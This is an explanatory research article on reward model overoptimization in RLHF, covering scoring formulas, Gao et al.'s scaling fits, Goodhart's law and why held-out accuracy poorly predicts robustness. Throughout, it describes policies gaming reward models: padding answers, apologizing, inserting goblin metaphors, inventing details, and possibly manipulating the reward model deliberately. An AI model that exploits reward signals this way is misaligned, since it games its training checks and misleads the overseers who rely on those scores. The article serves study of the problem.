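# Do better reward model representations delay overoptimization?

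## What is a reward model, and how can a policy exploit it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes a language model, called the policy, toward answers that score well.

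A reward model's score only approximates the quality of an answer. If training pushes a policy far enough toward high scores, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving and often get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. Some remedies focus on the reward model's representation, the vector of internal numbers from which it computes the score. Researchers have tried extra training losses, dedicated pretraining, contrastive objectives and ensembles of reward models, either to improve that representation or to make up for its faults. It is less clear whether these methods delay overoptimization or mostly make the reward model better at predicting comparisons it has not seen.

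### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this is not enough because good written answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing one.

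Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on language model answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The label records only which answer the person chose, so it doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

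To learn from many such pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, and a single score means nothing on its own.

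The score itself comes out of a modified language model. In the default design, which Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the network reads the prompt and the answer, and developers take its hidden state (the vector of internal activations) at the last token. A small final layer, the reward head, turns that vector into a number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

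Here y is the answer, h is the hidden state and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The dot means the reward head multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds the results. Liu and colleagues list vector lengths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. If h stayed frozen, finding w would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between hidden states. But training usually adjusts both h and w, so the comparisons change a representation first learned through next-token prediction.

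Under this formula, anything that moves h in the direction of w raises the score, whatever the cause. If some direction in the hidden state tracks answer length, and w has even a small positive component along it, a longer answer scores higher, all else equal. A flaw doesn't lower the score if it leaves h unchanged or shifts h at right angles to w. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can end up with the same score.

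### Two ways of applying pressure

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is the output. No weights change, and n is the only setting. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the original model.

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Best-of-n can only pick among answers that the original model already gives occasionally, whereas many rounds of reinforcement learning can lead the policy to routinely give an answer that the original model would almost never have written. Both methods are in current use. For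 example, *BiasReducer*, a 2026 paper on removing biases from reward models, applied best-of-n and a PPO relative called GRPO to the same reward model before and after editing it.

To track how far a policy has moved from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. Then

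KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words: draw answers from the current policy, work out how many times more probable each one is than it used to be, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy whose typical answer is 2.7 times as probable as before has moved about 1 nat, and at 10 nats the factor is about 22,000.

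Developers usually build this quantity into the training objective as a penalty. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets how much each nat costs. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include such a penalty as of 2026. The problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate: the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). So every extra β points of score multiply an answer's relative probability by 2.7, and it makes no difference whether the answer deserved those points. With β at 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 150 times more probable relative to its rivals than it should be. A larger β shrinks that factor, but it shrinks the benefit of correctly placed points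 too.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study that most later work builds on, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It produced no measurable gain in true quality at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n estimates the KL divergence from the original model, giving about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when every answer is very improbable and n is not too large, which is normally the case for answers of a paragraph or more.

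KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n does, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

### Longer answers, apologies and goblins

The best-documented exploit is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and the average reward rose by 0.82. They then grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared answers from before and after training within each band. At similar length, the gain was 0.02, or about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest came from longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on the other two datasets, leaving 27% unexplained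 for synthetic dialogues and 53% for technical questions.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer can be a better one. Simulated judges preferred the trained model's WebGPT answers to the original model's 58% of the time. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length, the figure was 56%. This suggests that the learned reward added very little beyond rewarding length. The judges may themselves have favored longer answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the answers improved.

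Policies can also exploit odder flaws in reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to apologies. The policy apologized more and more, and the training run collapsed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, where a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Mentions of goblins then spread to conversations where users had not selected that personality.

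A policy can exploit its reward model without understanding it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so if apologies score well, the policy will apologize more often.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. It is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a more precise version, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. They observed this in a wide range of simulated environments, but not in all of them.

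Ordinary noise is too weak to explain this. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Picking answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues make this argument and then point out that their own data contradict it. In their experiments a larger reward model stands in for true quality, and its score (the gold reward) first rose and then fell. So either the errors follow a different distribution, or something other than noise caused the fall.

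Length is a possible example. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better on average because they contain more. Once a policy has learned to lengthen every answer, the extra words are padding and length no longer correlates with quality, but w still increases the reward for longer answers. This is also why overoptimization differs from overfitting, a distinction Lambert stresses. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy has improved at a task that was specified slightly wrong.

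### What a better representation could mean

Saying that one reward model has a better representation than another may mean any of three things. The model may have higher held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons from the same source as its training data that it ranks correctly. It may have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, which means it transfers better to unfamiliar kinds of prompts or answers. Or it may contain fewer features that a policy can increase without improving the answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2026 paper on correcting for such features, lists several common ones besides length, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

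These properties don't always occur together, and length again gives the clearest evidence. On the WebGPT data, the standard reward model of Singhal and colleagues had a held-out accuracy of 61.5%, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Balancing also discards comparisons, which may account for part of the loss. Still, much of the model's accuracy on familiar answers seems to have come from their length. A different change to the training data cut the correlation to 0.35 and left accuracy slightly higher, at 62.5%, so the correlation can be reduced without losing accuracy.

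Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in five more recent reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Developers had trained several of these models on data curated to remove the bias toward long answers, and these models now sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The researchers then found the direction in the hidden state that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, and removed it before the reward head computed the score. This reduced the bias with no significant loss of benchmark accuracy. The same method worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), which apparently does not lie along any single direction.

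A reward model can lose an exploitable feature without becoming more accurate, and its accuracy can depend on an exploitable feature. Most methods for improving representations target ranking or transfer, which may or may not also leave a policy with less to exploit. It plausibly could, because if the hidden state encodes correctness more clearly, training can put weight on correctness instead of length. But the Bradley-Terry objective rewards any feature that predicts people's choices, and a richer hidden state offers more of these features, including some that stop tracking quality as soon as a policy starts to optimize for them.

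## How is overoptimization measured, and what would count as delaying it?

To find out whether a better reward model leaves a policy with less to exploit, researchers need to measure true quality at every stage of optimization. Using human judgments would be expensive, because the effects are often small and each stage would require many judgments. To avoid this cost, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a second, larger reward model, and many later experiments have borrowed their design.

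### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. The experiment defines true quality as this model's score, called the gold reward. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold reward won each comparison. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

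To put the curves on a common scale, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that answers score, on average, one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, and the gold reward fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Gold reward on a single question can rise, fall and rise again, and they note that the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

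The riddle also shows a weakness of the design, because the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer. Gold reward is itself the output of a reward model, so it can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to be correlated. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the exploitation will look like progress on the curve.

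### Two formulas for the curve

With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to each curve. A larger α makes gold reward climb faster, and a larger β bends the curve downward sooner. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, which researchers also call β.)

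Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't be right near the start of training. Alternatives without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. The proxy's scores rose roughly in proportion to d, but Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them satisfactorily.

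For best-of-n, they estimated KL divergence with the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this bound exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the policy's most likely answer. At n = 60,000, 2n(n − 1) is about 7 billion, so the guarantee is useful only if every possible answer is extremely unlikely. If two proxies rank the same pool of answers, comparing them at equal n avoids relying on the KL estimate.

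Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same shape in direct preference training, which adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In place of gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than a human-written one. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Their data support a rise followed by a fall, but don't settle which formula describes it.

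### Where the peak lies

Both formulas give the turning point directly. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero gives

d* = α/2β, with a peak gold reward of α²/4β

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak gold reward of βd*

In both cases the location of the peak depends only on the ratio of α to β. Its height depends on their sizes too.

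The table works through best-of-n with invented numbers.

| Reward model | α | β | KL at peak | n at peak | Gold reward at peak | Gold reward at n = 16 | Gold reward at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| β lower by 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| α higher by 10% | 1.1 | 0.25 | 4.84 | 340 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
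| Both lower | 0.7 | 0.14 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Cutting β by 20% raises the peak gold reward and moves the peak from best-of-150 to best-of-1,400. Raising α by 10% increases the peak reward almost as much but delays the peak far less. At n = 16, the model with the higher α has the higher gold reward, and the model with the lower β overtakes it only at about n = 150, where the baseline peaks. An experiment that stops at n = 16 therefore favors improvements in α and would mostly miss an improvement in β.

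The bottom row shows why a definition of delay has to include the height of the peak. This reward model peaks as late as the one with the lower β, but only because the answers it picks improve and then worsen more slowly as n grows. The baseline picks better answers at every n up to about 4,600, so this model would be a poor replacement for it.

In reinforcement learning, the turning point is much more sensitive because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats. If β falls by 20%, the peak moves to 70 nats. Underestimating β by 5% would move the estimate to 26 nats. A turning point estimated from a fitted reinforcement learning curve therefore needs a wide margin of error, especially if the training run stopped before gold reward fell.

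### What moved the curve

Larger proxies did better in experiments with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons. In best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, the peak then comes later and is also higher, which is a delay in the full sense.

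More data also raised gold reward and reduced the later decline, but the coefficients followed no clean trend, and there was no explicit law for data until *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gave one. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Gao and colleagues checked whether these proxies had trained for too few steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684 and no gain in gold reward, but a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantial gain. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold, though the researchers mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this.

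In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They tested only these two policy sizes, with similar results for a small and a large proxy. If this pattern holds generally, the turning point depends much more on the reward model than on the policy, so improving the reward model is a sensible way to try to delay it.

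The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not move the peak in gold reward. It can keep a policy from reaching the peak, which is useful in practice but doesn't count as delaying overoptimization. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward but not gold reward, so the gap between them widened.

Turning points in nats can't be compared between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because KL divergence grows with log n in best-of-n, while in PPO without a KL penalty it grew with roughly the square of the number of training steps. When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

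Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, a better representation could help only by lowering the loss. They plotted gold reward at n = 1,000 against loss and called the result weak evidence for their guess. The plot covers only one level of optimization pressure, and because the proxies differed only in size and data, it can't show what happens when the training objective changes.

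### Errors that dilute and errors that reverse

Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error in the proxy. The simpler kind is the independent, bell-curved noise that slows the rise in true quality without reversing it. If quality and error both average zero, the average true quality of answers with proxy score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Only a fixed fraction of any gain in proxy reward is real, however hard the policy optimizes. Gao and colleagues call this dilution regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the gap between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

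For gold reward to fall, the error must be of some other kind. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the argument about noise to any error that is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare. With such an error, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high average score from a few answers with extreme errors, while barely moving from its starting point and without its answers improving on average.

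Heavy-tailed errors are probably not why the curves bend, though. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling, and found that the scores were close to a bell curve. They measured scores rather than errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the scores. They think the assumption that errors are independent of quality is more likely to fail. If errors are independent, a better answer always has a better chance of a high score, so favoring high scores can never push average quality below where it started, however heavy the tails. If gold reward falls below its starting level, some errors must therefore be tied to quality, with answers getting high scores because of features that make them worse.

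Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and hence most of β, to extremal Goodhart. In this kind of failure, patterns such as the link between length and quality stop holding once the policy's answers leave the range on which the proxy was trained. They therefore read the fall in β with proxy size as a gain in robustness. This is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, since they did not measure the errors separately. They also warn that the formulas may break down for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not.

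On this reading, an intervention that makes scores less noisy on ordinary answers should raise α, and one that keeps scores sensible on unusual answers should lower β. Held-out comparisons usually use answers from a policy close to the starting one, where d is near zero and the β term has little effect, so held-out accuracy is mainly evidence about α. A representation could improve held-out accuracy noticeably without reducing the errors that cause the decline.

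### Other ways to measure it

Researchers have since proposed several alternatives to fitting α and β. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the "hacking threshold", the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They also present a theorem that under best-of-n, true reward either moves steadily in one direction or has exactly one peak or trough. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. For example, if true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score, 10 for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others, average true reward rises until about n = 3, falls until n is in the twenties, and then rises again. A single peak is common in practice, but researchers should check for it in their own data.

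Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measure overoptimization with one number. They fit the best-of-n formula to both proxy and gold reward, then divide the area between the two curves by the area under the gold curve. They worked with math problems, so they could use the correctness of the final answer as gold reward and avoid relying on a gold model that might be flawed. The number is a good summary of how far proxy reward departs from gold reward, but it doesn't distinguish gold reward that rises more slowly than proxy reward from gold reward that falls. If gold reward always rose by half as much as proxy reward, the measure would be 1, even though gold reward never fell.

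*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean proxy reward with mean gold reward misses disagreements between the two rewards on the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. It compares the full distributions of scores instead.

Gold reward sometimes levels off instead of clearly falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600, and the drop afterwards was not statistically significant. The share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain still rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end of that run. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, and gold reward declined more in an exploratory run with a looser one. When gold reward levels off, there is no clear turning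 point to delay, so researchers can only compare where the plateau begins and how high it is.

Answers can also get worse while gold reward plateaus. Wang and colleagues separately asked their policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. After training against the Qwen proxy, the policies invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% before. The prompts used to measure gold reward rarely included such questions.

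### What a claim of delay has to show

The top of the curve is nearly flat, which makes turning points hard to locate. For the baseline in the table, gold reward is within 4% of its peak from about n = 34 to n = 860. Measurement noise could put the highest observed point almost anywhere in that range, so two identical reward models could seem to have very different turning points. Taking the highest point on a noisy curve also exaggerates the peak and the decline after it, so Wang and colleagues smooth the curve before measuring the drop.

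A convincing claim that some change to a reward model delays overoptimization would need the following:

- Gold reward for both reward models, at pressures well past the baseline's peak. If the improved model's curve has not turned by then, the experiment gives only a minimum for its turning point.
- A peak at least as high as the baseline's.
- The same starting policy and the same optimization method for both, with pressure measured by n or KL divergence. Training steps are a poor substitute, since a reward model whose scores are merely smaller may move the policy more slowly.
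- Several training runs of each reward model, and a margin of error on the turning point as well as on the gold reward.
- A check on the gold reward from a source unlikely to share the proxy's mistakes, such as correct answers or human judges. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models built on different base models and compared them with judges from a third family, which agreed with them on about 86% of pairs.
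- For claims about representations in particular, some way to separate robustness from accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen proxy on 3,000 comparisons instead of 20,000, which brought its held-out accuracy down from 87% to about 80%, level with the Llama proxy. If two reward models rank familiar answers equally well and one still has a later and higher peak, greater accuracy on familiar comparisons can't be the explanation.

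## Does higher held-out accuracy mean more robustness to optimization?

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, and papers on reward models often use it as their main evidence of improvement. But it is an average over pairs of ordinary answers, whereas optimization selects the answers that the reward model scores highest, which may be a small and unusual fraction of what the policy can write.

Suppose 0.1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw, such as a made-up reference, and a reward model scores these answers above all others but otherwise ranks answers perfectly. Only about one held-out pair in 500 contains a flawed answer, so this error lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n selects a flawed answer whenever there is one among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

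The table compares this reward model with one that lacks this flaw but adds independent, normally distributed noise to every score, which lowers its accuracy to 80%. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and flawed answers have a quality of −1.

| n | Chance of a flawed candidate | Gold reward, flawed model (99.8% accurate) | Gold reward, noisy model (80% accurate) |
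|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.56 | 2.62 |

With the flawed model, gold reward peaks at around n = 100 and loses about three quarters of its gain by n = 1,000. With the noisy model, gold reward keeps rising. The flawed model, which is the more accurate of the two, is the better choice up to about n = 150, so an experiment with small n would rank the models in the same order as their accuracy.

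*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a general version. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible quality. A defect in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until n is in the hundreds. At n = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores.

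Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare flaw too. Suppose 0.1% of answers have a flaw that the reward model overrates by half a point. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give flawed answers 13% of the time, or 96% if the flaw were overrated by a full point. But training may take a long time to reach that policy, because the model rarely writes flawed answers and so is rarely rewarded for them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong scores barely change the result of training if the answers they apply to are improbable enough. The probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Rare flaws are therefore mainly a danger with large n or long training runs.

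*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can make only small errors on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best available. Preventing this requires coverage, which means that the training data must include every kind of answer an optimized policy might give, often enough for mistakes on it to show up in the average error. If every possible answer makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, then the error on any single answer is at most ε/p. But if some kind of answer makes up only a millionth of the data, an error of 10 points on it adds only 0.00001 to the average. No dataset covers everything a language model can write, so a reward model has to generalize to answers unlike those in its training data. Held-out accuracy gives little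 information about how well it does this, which depends partly on its representation.

### Different outcomes at similar accuracy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts outcomes in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each one. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and divided the policy's gain in gold reward by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

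Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of answer pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate it for best-of-n. But under PPO, accuracy left about 59% of the variation in outcomes unexplained, and policies trained against reward models of similar accuracy had quite different results. The design probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be for reward models with different training objectives. Those can differ in many ways, while the ten tested here differed mainly in how noisy their labels were.

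Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if independent, bell-curved noise were the only kind of error. Accuracy would then determine the outcome completely. Their equations reduce to

real share of any gain in proxy reward = sin²(π(a − 1/2))

where a is accuracy on random pairs of the policy's answers. The real share is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% and 84% at 87%, and gold reward never falls. Their best-of-n results included outliers that do not fit this curve. When the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly dropped at high KL divergence. When it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some with accuracy similar to that of proxies in the other group. So accuracy did not reveal which pairs would have a turning point.

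*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out a judgment before choosing an answer, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed. This is only one pair of reward models, and they differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the collapse. It still counts against Gao and colleagues' guess that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, although accuracy is a cruder measure than loss.

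A robotics experiment shows that a reward model can be accurate on average but poor at recognizing a failure that becomes more common during training. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little and were easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

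Task success was still rising, so this isn't overoptimization in the usual sense. But it has the same cause, and Luo and colleagues show that stronger optimization can also make success fall. Under weak optimization, a type of answer becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average score of all the answers it might replace. Since those are often mostly bad, a bad answer can become more common by outscoring the other bad ones, even if good answers score higher.

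### Why a reward model also has to separate answers

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives three answers scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the right order, is as accurate as one that gives them 0, 1 and 2. The size of the gaps can make a large difference in reinforcement learning, but it makes none in best-of-n, where only the ranking matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one.

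Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why in terms of reward variance, which measures how much scores differ among the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, compare each answer's score with the average and adjust the policy in proportion to the difference. If all the probable answers have nearly the same score, every difference is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. The objective is then nearly flat around the current policy, even if much better answers exist.

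Razin and colleagues prove that this flatness persists as training proceeds. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so if variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time increases tenfold. The bound applies to both gold and proxy reward.

Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise gold reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can be faster by giving one very good answer a much higher score than any other. The policy quickly moves toward that answer, so the model's mistakes elsewhere hardly matter. This is an extreme construction, and they stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad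 for training.

Multiplying all scores by 10 would increase reward variance a hundredfold, so the reward models were put on a common scale before they were compared. The remaining differences in variance depend on which answers a reward model scores differently. It may give excellent answers much higher scores than terrible ones, yet barely distinguish between the mediocre answers that the policy actually writes.

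For their main experiment, they used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold model and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five proxies, varying the share of prompts whose training comparisons used the policy's own answers. The other prompts used answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers written by other models. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. In the table, on-policy accuracy is measured on the policy's own answers and off-policy accuracy on UltraFeedback answers.

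| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass over the training prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The corresponding rank correlations were 0.71, 0.20 and −0.54. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold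 reward itself.

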